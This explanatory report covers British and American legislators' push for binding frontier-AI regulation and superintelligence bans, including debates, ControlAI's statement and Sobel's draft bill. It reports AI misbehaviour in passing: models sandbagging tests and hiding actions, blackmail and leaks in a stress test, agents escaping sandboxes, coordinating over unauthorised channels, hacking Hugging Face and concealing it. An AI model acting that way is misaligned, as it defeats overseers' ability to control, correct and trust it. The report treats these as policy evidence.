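# Legislators' calls for binding regulation of frontier AI and the existential-risk arguments behind them

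## Background: frontier AI, safety institutes and how legislators can act

A growing number of legislators, most visibly in the United Kingdom and since 2026 in the United States, want binding laws for the few companies building the most capable artificial intelligence. Many of them argue that such systems could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. In Britain, the non-profit ControlAI has organised much of the pressure since late 2024. Its supporters disagree about whether the law should put duties on developers or ban the most dangerous kind of AI. Other politicians think that existing law and cooperation with the companies are enough, and some would prefer a general AI law based on people's rights and on harms already happening.

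### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write computer code, answer scientific questions and produce images, whereas older AI tools each did one job. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by this range of uses. The most capable models change over time, so a law that listed particular models would soon be out of date. Companies increasingly run frontier models as agents, giving the model a task and access to a computer and leaving it to work for hours or days. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and cannot recall them afterwards. According to the committee, firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the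 leading models, which puts them largely beyond the reach of British law.

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), usually means AI that would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental work. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, still describes it as hypothetical and notes a continuing debate about whether it is possible. Legislators have tended to define it by the danger it poses. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 covers systems that could seriously damage British security because they can neutralise or get round the human authorities. Politicians may therefore mean different things by "superintelligence", since a system could meet the bill's definition without outthinking people at everything, and a far more intelligent system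 that stayed obedient might not meet it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. The House of Lords Library, drawing on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop supervising the system, perhaps because its decisions are too fast or opaque to check, because they trust automated answers too much, or because competition pushes firms to automate more than they can oversee. In the active form, the system itself undermines control. It might do so because someone designed it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what people intend. Misalignment can arise, for example, when developers set a goal that only roughly matches what they want. A misaligned system could hide its actions or deliberately do badly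 in safety tests so that testers underestimate it. In one stress test that the Library cites, models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information inside a simulated company.

At the end of 2025 the Library reported that experts agreed AI systems were not yet capable of undermining human control. The picture became more complicated in the summer of 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described incidents in which agents went well beyond what their operators intended. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels they were not meant to have. Rough adds that agents running on an OpenAI model hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps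 to conceal it. All the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and Narayan said that existing good security practice would almost certainly have prevented them. His account does not suggest that people were unable to switch the agents off, so these were failures of containment rather than a full loss of control.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, whatever the cause. The Lords Library reports that some experts think losing control of an AI could cause harm on that scale if the AI had, or gained, control over systems such as weapons or finance. Most imaginable losses of control would cause far less harm. People could also do enormous damage with an AI that obeyed them perfectly, for instance by using it to engineer a virus, which Rough lists under misuse.

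Binding regulation imposes legal duties that a court, regulator or minister can enforce with penalties or orders. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks little beyond its reputation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most management of AI risk was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. British law also offers an intermediate option, a power to regulate that ministers can choose whether to use. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but Rough notes that the government had made none by October 2026.

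Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Most have no power to compel companies. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), was the first. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament. AISI tests models before and after release, but it is not a regulator and needs the companies' consent to access unreleased models.

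### From the extinction statement to the missing bill

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces British worries about catastrophic AI to about 2012, when deep learning began its rapid rise. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. But a Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and judged that the real risks and opportunities were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". By 2022 the government had decided to let existing regulators oversee how AI is used, with a light touch, and not to regulate the underlying technology.

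OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy, so people who disagreed about all of these could easily sign it. Campaigners have since cited the companies' own warnings against them. CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* quotes ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, complaining that some of the firms lobbying to stall regulation also say AI could destroy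 humanity.

In November 2023 the Conservative government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that named "unintended issues of control" as a source of substantial risk. The declaration committed them to understanding such risks better but placed no duty on any company. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the government launched AISI there, then called the AI Safety Institute. Ministers of the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications.

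That government was Labour, whose 2024 election manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the commitment in July 2024. The Lords Library traces what happened next. In January 2025 the government said it meant to give AISI a basis in statute. In March a minister said the government was still refining its proposals and would consult the public. In June the *Guardian* reported that the government had replaced its plans for a short AI bill with plans for a more comprehensive one in the next parliamentary session. On 3 December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs she was considering action in specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill".

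No bill had appeared by then. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), published on the Labour news site LabourList, urged the party to keep its promise and attributed the delay to competing priorities. Kendall's department replied to critics that a range of existing rules already regulated AI. According to Rough's October 2026 briefing, the government had still not legislated on the manifesto promise.

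### What a legislator can do

Most members of Parliament are not ministers and cannot make law by themselves. Their options range from gestures with no procedural effect to changes to the text of an Act.

Signing a public statement is one of the weaker ways legislators can act. It obliges nobody to respond, but it shows ministers and party managers how many colleagues care about a subject. More than 100 politicians had signed ControlAI's call by December 2025, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Sobel counted over 125 parliamentarians around mid-2026.

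Questions and debates force a minister to answer in public. In the Lords, a peer can table a question for short debate, in which other peers speak and a minister replies, but the House does not vote. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, obtained one for 8 January 2026 on how the government was keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. The nearest equivalent for MPs is a debate in Westminster Hall, a second debating room, where the motion states only that the House has considered a subject. MPs discussed AI safety there on 10 December 2025. A backbench debate in the main chamber is more prestigious and can end in a vote, but the result does not bind the government. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described the debate planned for 19 November 2026 as the first in that chamber on the subject. Peers have also asked for a regular slot for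 questions on AI. The reply in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was that existing procedures were flexible enough and that the responsible committee had no plans to try one.

A select committee is a cross-party group of members who take evidence over weeks or months and publish recommendations, to which the government is expected to reply. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives the usual deadline as two months. Ministers may reject every recommendation, but they have to do so in writing and point by point, which a debate never requires. Evidence sessions can also put some pressure on companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a sitting at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left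 over safety concerns, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to answer them. That committee published its report on 18 November 2026, so a reply is due in mid-January 2027 if the usual deadline applies. The chairs of the select committees also question the prime minister together, as the Liaison Committee.

A private member's bill is a law proposed by someone outside the government. Under the Ten Minute Rule, an MP has ten minutes to argue for a new law, one opponent may speak against it for as long, and the House decides whether the bill can be introduced. Introduction counts as the first reading. The bill then needs a second reading, on its principle, a committee stage, a report stage and a third reading, and must pass the same stages in the other House before royal assent makes it law. Few private members' bills become law. The government controls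 most of the Commons timetable and leaves private members a limited number of Fridays, on which bills from an annual ballot of MPs take priority. Parallel Parliament, a site that tracks legislation, notes that a bill that is not high in the day's order is unlikely to progress unless nobody objects to it. Sobel's bill was even less likely to pass because the government declined to support it. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) observes that members often propose such bills to raise awareness of an issue.

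An amendment to a government bill starts from a better position, because the bill will probably pass. If both Houses accept the amendment, it becomes law with the rest of the bill. But it must fall within the subject of the bill, and a government with a majority can vote it down in the Commons. Members therefore often table an amendment to get a promise from the minister, then withdraw it. Sobel has also used this route. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* sets out his proposal, supported by more than ten MPs, to add an emergency power over data centres to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Narayan said in October 2026 that the government was considering how that bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats.

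In the US Congress, a bill goes first to a committee, which can block it by not acting on it. It must then pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical words, and ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. The bill becomes law if the president signs it or if two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Bills not enacted by the end of a two-year Congress lapse, which for 2026 bills means the beginning of January 2027.

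### Main events, December 2025 to November 2026

- **December 2025:** ControlAI's call for binding regulation passes 100 political supporters in the UK.
- **10 December 2025:** MPs debate AI safety in Westminster Hall.
- **8 January 2026:** Date set for Lord Fairfax's short debate in the Lords.
- **26 January 2026:** Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asks the government about superintelligence in the Lords, as Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records.
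- **February 2026:** The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- **Summer 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI report incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions.
- **7 September 2026:** Narayan makes a statement to Parliament on the incidents.
- **8 September 2026:** Sobel introduces his bill to ban superintelligence.
- **11 September 2026:** More than 70 MPs and peers ask the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.
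- **14 September 2026:** The Joint Committee on Human Rights publishes its report on AI.
- **23 September 2026:** Senator Bernie Sanders and progressive Democrats press for a US ban, as Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports.
- **12 October 2026:** Narayan announces plans for a team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.
- **13 October 2026:** The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opens its AI inquiry.
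- **13 November 2026:** Date set for the second reading of Sobel's bill.
- **18 November 2026:** The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee publishes *Guardrails for growth*.
- **19 November 2026:** Date set for the Commons chamber debate led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake.
- **30 November 2026:** Burnham answers MPs on AI and sets out new safety principles, according to Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

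## The case for legal duties on developers of the most capable AI

Supporters of legal duties want Parliament to decide what the developers of frontier AI must do to keep their models safe, and to penalise companies that fail to do it. Put as strongly as their speeches and articles allow, their argument runs as follows:

1. The leading developers say they are trying to build superintelligence, and nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control.
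2. Competition prevents any one of them from slowing down until somebody does know.
3. A company can drop a voluntary promise once the promise becomes expensive.
4. Only law can hold all the companies to the same standard at once, so that a careful company does not lose out to a careless one.
5. A law aimed at the few companies with the most powerful general models would leave specialised AI free, and the country would keep the benefits.
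6. Labour promised such a law in its 2024 manifesto and won the election.
7. So Parliament should put enforceable duties on those companies.

Much of the evidence about control comes from the developers. In the December 2025 LabourList article, the Labour MP Alex Sobel quoted OpenAI's view that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", which the company said would take more technical work. AISI has since reached a similar view. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports a letter in which its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, told the prime minister that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This part of the argument requires only that control is unproven, so someone can accept it while doubting that superintelligence is close or that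 it would kill anyone.

The case for legal duties depends mainly on the claim about competition. Suppose two companies could each hold back a new model for six months to test it properly. If only one of them waits, it loses customers and investors to the other, and an untested model reaches the public anyway. Each company therefore does better by releasing, whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer that both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the law required both companies to run the tests, neither would lose customers or investors to the other by waiting.

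Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, applied this reasoning to AI in a Lords debate on 29 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said each company feels compelled to go faster because its competitors are doing so. He noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had just said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Tom Lue, a vice-president at the same company, told an interviewer that a race to the bottom would be "a terrible outcome for society", as quoted by CARE. These remarks fit the argument, though a company that makes a conditional offer gives up nothing until the condition is met. The prisoner's dilemma also doesn't settle which rule to adopt. Compulsory tests, a pause and a permanent ban would all stop one company from profiting from another's caution, if the law covered every serious competitor.

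Recent events give some support to both sides of the debate over voluntary promises. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, writes that the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. By then the FBI already knew of the incident. A legal duty to report incidents would not have helped, since OpenAI could not report what it had not noticed, but a duty to monitor its tests might have. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, concedes that the case for regulation in 2024 relied heavily on capabilities that did not yet exist. He thinks it is much stronger now that Anthropic's Mythos model has found thousands of unknown security flaws, and he objects that the company's owners decided who could use it. But Anthropic kept Mythos from general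 release even though no law required it to. Supporters of regulation would answer that the next company to build such a model might release it.

### The ControlAI statement and its signatories

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which it asks politicians to sign, is four sentences long. The first says that scientists and heads of AI companies gave the 2023 warning about extinction, which a politician can accept without sharing their fear. The second says that specialised AI, such as that used in science and medicine, boosts growth, innovation and public services.

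The third is much bolder: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It makes no exception for a superintelligence that people had learned to control. In the last sentence, signatories ask the UK to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". They do not mention tests, penalties or a ban. Labour made the promise as an election pledge, so Conservative signatories are asking their opponents to keep it.

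The list grew from more than 100 names in December 2025 to 125 by 5 May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Its writer, lgonza, belongs to a group that works with ControlAI and relied partly on ControlAI's figures. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The Commons signatories made up about 7 per cent of MPs. The names include a former Conservative AI minister, Viscount Camrose, a former Labour defence secretary, Lord Browne of Ladyton, and the bishops of Oxford and Hereford. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour party, and Sir Desmond Swayne, from the right of the Conservatives, also signed.

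### The Commons debate of 10 December 2025

A week before the Westminster Hall debate, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that there was great uncertainty about superintelligence but the possibility "must be taken seriously". Iqbal Mohamed, the MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened the debate with help from the campaign group PauseAI. He wanted the government to urgently introduce an AI bill with cross-party backing, and perhaps to set up an AI select committee.

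Mohamed's reasons, in the transcript published by Westminster Brief, ranged from job losses and fraud to human extinction. The most concrete was a spying campaign that Anthropic had disclosed the month before, in which a group backed by the Chinese state used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations. The AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion by itself. On loss of control, he relied mainly on warnings from well-known scientists and on experiments in which models had deceived people. One of his examples was Cicero, a Meta system that learned to make and break alliances in the board game *Diplomacy*. Players often win that game by breaking alliances, so Cicero is good evidence that training can produce deception, but not that AI systems want power.

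Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and ControlAI signatory, came closest to describing a legal duty. She asked for a bill requiring evaluations of frontier models before release, and for companies to be open about safety. She also doubted the government's assurance that the companies were honouring their international agreements. Shockat Adam, the MP for Leicester South, wanted independent oversight and a stronger statutory remit for AISI. Another MP called for a global prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could control it. Most of the remaining speeches were about chatbots, deepfakes, copyright and bias, which a law limited to a handful of frontier developers would only partly address.

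Some MPs had reservations. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, compared regulating AI as a technology to regulating the wheel instead of the car. He also warned that an AI system can give different answers to the same question, which makes ordinary software testing unreliable because it checks for an expected result. This is a problem for compulsory testing, since a model could pass and still misbehave later. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described a digital copy of himself that answered constituents' questions. Stricter limits made it safer but much less useful, and he shut it down because refining it within those limits would have taken his team away from casework. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that uncertainty about the government's plans was discouraging investment, but he thought it naive to expect hostile states to observe international rules on AI.

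Narayan replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use, such as when an employer or a bank applies it to a decision. He said data protection, equality, competition and online safety law already applied there. A Labour MP who had specialised in equality law interrupted to say that she knew of no British case about the kind of algorithmic bias she had described. In response to Dodds's request, Narayan said only that the government did not speculate on legislation but would keep Parliament informed about the timing of any consultation.

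### The Lords debate of 8 January 2026

ControlAI helped Lord Fairfax of Cameron prepare his speech, which began with a warning by the head of MI5 that autonomous AI might one day evade human control. According to the record published by Parallel Parliament (2026), he asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He argued that companies were racing towards superintelligence, which might arrive as early as 2030, and were building machines that could improve themselves. To explain why people could not simply pull the plug, he cited the film *Ex Machina*, though a film can only illustrate that fear and is not evidence for it.

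Twelve peers spoke before the minister, and nine of them are on ControlAI's list, but they wanted different things. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative, supported a prohibition "unless and until we know how it can be controlled". He also asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, was at least as worried about dependence on American suppliers. That week the Ministry of Defence had awarded the US software company Palantir a £240 million contract, and she argued that a state has no sovereignty over systems it cannot inspect or abandon. She thought AI would escape control because people had designed systems for which no one was responsible, not because it suddenly became clever. She wanted audits carried out in Britain and more power for AISI.

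Viscount Camrose wanted an agreed international definition of artificial general intelligence, better coordination between the bodies writing global standards, and work on how to turn human goals into enforceable rules. He did not ask for a ban or a British law on developers. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked for binding legislation based on international standards for testing, risk management and transparency.

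Lord Leong, answering for the government, described AISI's tests of more than 30 frontier models and a fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. He did not take up any of Fairfax's three requests. When he repeated that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, Clement-Jones asked whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong said the government was still working out whether to regulate infrastructure, data, models or uses, and that a single bill covering everything would be very difficult.

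The difficulty of covering everything is a weak objection to a law that would cover only the most powerful systems. Clement-Jones's question also looks stronger after the summer of 2026. The agents that broke out of their test environments did so before any customer had used them, so rules that apply at the point of use would barely have applied. A duty on the developer would at least apply at that earlier stage.

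### What a signature stands for

The statement joins a claim about superintelligence to a request for "binding regulation", a term that covers both compulsory testing and an outright ban. In his LabourList article, Sobel cited the manifesto pledge and the 100 signatures, but the bill he proposed would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the likely regulator. A politician could have signed the statement in the hope of compulsory testing without asking for a ban.

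ControlAI has called for both regulation and a ban. It invites MPs to champion a "surgical" bill to regulate frontier systems, and says it has given a full draft to the prime minister's office. Its account of its UK work calls for prohibiting superintelligence. Others have described the list of signatories to suit their own subjects. CARE said the signatories wanted strong regulation. Ahmed wrote that they backed formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in summer 2026, Sobel correctly described the 125 as supporters of binding regulation, but at the end of an argument for a worldwide ban.

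What signatories have supported since January 2026 is a better guide to their views:

| Signatory | When | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt | January 2026 | An international moratorium, with development to proceed only if it is safe and controllable | Parallel Parliament |
| Bishop of Hereford | January 2026 | An international moratorium until machines have something like human wisdom and people can shut them down safely | Parallel Parliament |
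| Sir Desmond Swayne | March 2026 | A ministerial power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency | lgonza |
| John McDonnell | March and September 2026 | The same emergency power, then Sobel's ban | lgonza; Stan |
| Baroness Berger | July 2026 | Recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, guardrails, and investment in British AI | Ahmed |
| Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and Lord Butler | September 2026 | Sobel's ban and an international agreement | Stan |

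Lord Browne also went well beyond asking for regulation. Browne (2026) argues in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. Baroness Foster had made a milder request in the January debate, for a regulatory environment that encouraged the benefits of AI while guarding against its harms.

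More than 70 MPs and peers signed the September letter supporting the ban, so a large part of the group at Westminster may well favour one. But the lists differ. Stan names the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin, who was not on ControlAI's list in May, among the letter's signatories. Even if all the other signatories were on both lists, at least a dozen of the 93 did not sign the letter, though some of them may have missed it. The 125 signatures are therefore solid evidence that politicians from every main tradition want some law on frontier AI, but much weaker evidence of which law they want.

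The wording of the statement does not settle the matter either. The third sentence points towards a ban, because if superintelligence "would" compromise security, it makes little sense to permit it after a test. The request in the fourth points towards rules for systems that companies will go on building. Goldsmith's "unless and until" suggests a way to combine the two. A law could forbid a company to build a system until it had shown that people could control it. This would be a very demanding safety duty, or a ban if no company could ever meet it. The practical disagreement would then be over what counts as proof and who judges it.

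Some of the clearest support for legal duties without a ban comes from peers who are not on the list. In the debate of 29 January, Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, said a moratorium would be unenforceable. He asked the government instead to consult on giving AISI a statutory basis and on legally requiring companies to open their models for safety testing. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. She wanted companies to be required to report what they were doing with AI and submit to audit.

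Ministers have moved closer to accepting what these requests ask for than to putting it into law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that developers should be open about what they know and quick to report incidents, and that independent experts should be able to check how they manage risks. Self reports that he offered these as principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to pursue during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Supporters of legislation can cite AISI's letter as a reason not to wait that long. In it, De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI progress might arrive only once the acceleration was already under way.

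## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Legal duties on developers make sense if a company can build a system, test it and withdraw it when it fails. Supporters of prohibition think that a company could not withdraw a superintelligent system. A regulator can close a nuclear power station by revoking its licence, because the station stops when its operators switch it off. If an AI system could prevent people from switching it off, a failed test might show that it was dangerous when they could no longer stop it, so the law would have to prohibit the system before anyone built it.

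Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords on 29 January 2026 that ministers wanted to regulate how people use AI, but that once a system surpasses human intelligence in every domain, people will have lost the ability to control it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Greater intelligence alone would not make a system uncontrollable, since people often employ and dismiss others who are cleverer than they are. The system would also need to have aims of its own and resist correction.

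The claim that nobody can control a superintelligence could mean that nobody knows how yet, in which case a halt should end when somebody finds out, or that nobody ever will, in which case only a permanent ban makes sense. Most of the politicians argue that nobody knows how yet, but the two bills of September 2026, one at Westminster and one in Washington, would ban superintelligence permanently.

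Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, gave a reason for prohibition that would apply even if people found a reliable way to control superintelligence. He said a small group in charge of an obedient superintelligence could use it to concentrate economic and political power and leave most people powerless.

### The Lords debate of 29 January 2026

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, with help from ControlAI, opened the debate by asking what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium. He said he was no Luddite and praised a government scheme to bring AI experts into public services. To argue that the danger was real, he relied partly on AISI, the government's own institute, which had written in December that unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

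Hunt thought an agreement was possible because the military powers had a common interest in one. Each wants AI for the advantage it might bring, but each also risks losing control of its own weapons and infrastructure. He admitted that it was a poor time for treaties, but took encouragement from Cold War arms control and the Warnock committee on embryo research. His proposal was less restrictive than the title of his debate. He wanted safeguards so that the development of superintelligence "proceeds only in a safe and controllable manner", which would let it continue under a strict condition.

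The Bishop of Hereford wanted a complete halt. He distinguished intelligence from wisdom and from love, which he defined, following Thomas Aquinas, as willing the good of another. He argued that an international moratorium was the only safe course until "these virtues can be woven into machines" and people had the means to shut the machines down safely. Engineers could at least try to test whether a shutdown works, but there is no accepted test for wisdom or love, so governments that adopted the bishop's condition would have no agreed way of knowing when they had met it.

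Clement-Jones had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international appeal with a different condition. It calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, along with strong public support. Governments could measure both with surveys, but they would have to decide how broad the consensus must be. Baroness Foster, who had made a milder request three weeks earlier, urged ministers to lead international efforts to prohibit superintelligence. She wanted verifiable commitments from every major AI-developing nation.

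Several peers disagreed. Lord Patel, a crossbencher, said moratoriums would not work and would hold back research into how proteins cause and prevent disease. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, hoped the minister would confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, because inquiry and discovery are deeply ingrained in people. Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first if the West restricted itself. He preferred to spend heavily on checking models and to look for a kill switch that Britain could offer to the world.

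Markham objected to a unilateral moratorium, whereas Hunt had asked for an international one. But Markham's objection is directly relevant to what came later, because a British statute banning superintelligence would be unilateral until other countries passed similar bans.

Replying for the government, Baroness Lloyd of Effra repeated its position on regulating AI at the point of use, called AISI's cooperation with the companies the best way to proceed, and ended by saying that Britain needs to be competitive in AI. She did not mention a moratorium, and Hunt could take her reply as an implicit refusal.

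### Alex Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel introduced his bill, which ControlAI had drafted, on 8 September 2026. An earlier version, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, sets out in 42 sections how the ban would work.

The draft defines a superintelligence by its danger to the state. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. A prosecutor would have to show only that the system could do such damage, not that it had harmed anyone. The definition would therefore probably cover a completely obedient system if its owner could use it to paralyse the police, so it would address Strasburger's worry about small groups as well as the fear of losing control.

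This definition is hard to apply in court. Ordinary burglars circumvent the police, so the "circumvent" requirement is easy to meet, and a verdict would depend almost entirely on whether the damage to national security would be serious. Only an actual defeat of the army would conclusively prove that a system can defeat it. Before then, a jury would have to rely on experts who extrapolated from tests and disagreed with each other.

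The draft therefore also restricts what it calls precursors, meaning things that might lead to a superintelligence. Some are resources, above all computing power. The home secretary could require large suppliers of computing power to keep a register of their customers, and any supplier would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. Other precursors are skills that a model can exercise without meaningful human direction. The draft lists four:

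- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring enough money or credit to buy infrastructure and services
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or robots that can injure people

The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions against material improvements in these skills. Developers would, for example, filter their training data and avoid rewarding a model for the forbidden behaviour.

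The last kind of precursor is what the draft calls an accelerant, a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely. The only accelerant it names is automated AI research and development, and pursuing that would itself be a crime.

Under the draft, anyone who intentionally developed a superintelligence, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would have to order the models involved destroyed unless it needed them as evidence. The same penalties would apply to automating AI research and to work designed to improve a precursor skill, because the draft counts such work as facilitating superintelligence. Ministers would have to set up a scheme to protect whistle-blowers and a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution did not stop companies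 from admitting accidents.

Two provisions distinguish the draft from a safety duty. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that it meant to produce benefits or had followed a voluntary safety code. A court deciding whether a developer had been reckless would also have to ignore extra precautions for managing a superintelligence once it existed, so research into keeping such a system obedient would not help the developer escape conviction. Hunt had wanted development to continue if it was controllable, but the draft gives companies no way to prove that and get permission.

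The draft also binds the Crown, so it covers AI projects run by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Some of the drafting still needs correction. For example, the section that sets the fine for ignoring the prescribed precautions mistakenly cites a subsection that places a duty on the home secretary.

The home secretary would have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, with inspections and measures to bring in countries that stayed out. The draft requires at least one ministerial meeting every six months and an annual report to Parliament. These duties require only an attempt, so a government with little enthusiasm could meet them by holding the meetings and writing the reports.

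Three days after the bill was introduced, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

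The second reading was due on Friday 13 November, but nobody seems to have published an account of a debate. On 30 November, Burnham offered MPs principles for an international agreement, but they fall well short of the ban requested in the letter.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Their main evidence was that AI companies were already losing control. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. It says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, about twice as long as some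 other accounts report.

The release also cites the companies' own promises as an argument for legislation. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. According to the sponsors, none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. The bill would have the government judge whether the condition for stopping has been met. At present each company makes that judgement itself, so it can always reply that the condition has not yet arisen.

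The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), a summary from the day of the announcement, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That definition might well have covered chatbots already on sale. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a narrower definition in the text introduced three weeks later, which covers systems that outperform people in most mental domains or tasks, or that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power.

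The bill would also pause development of advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket, set its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. The pause has no fixed end date in this account, so a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

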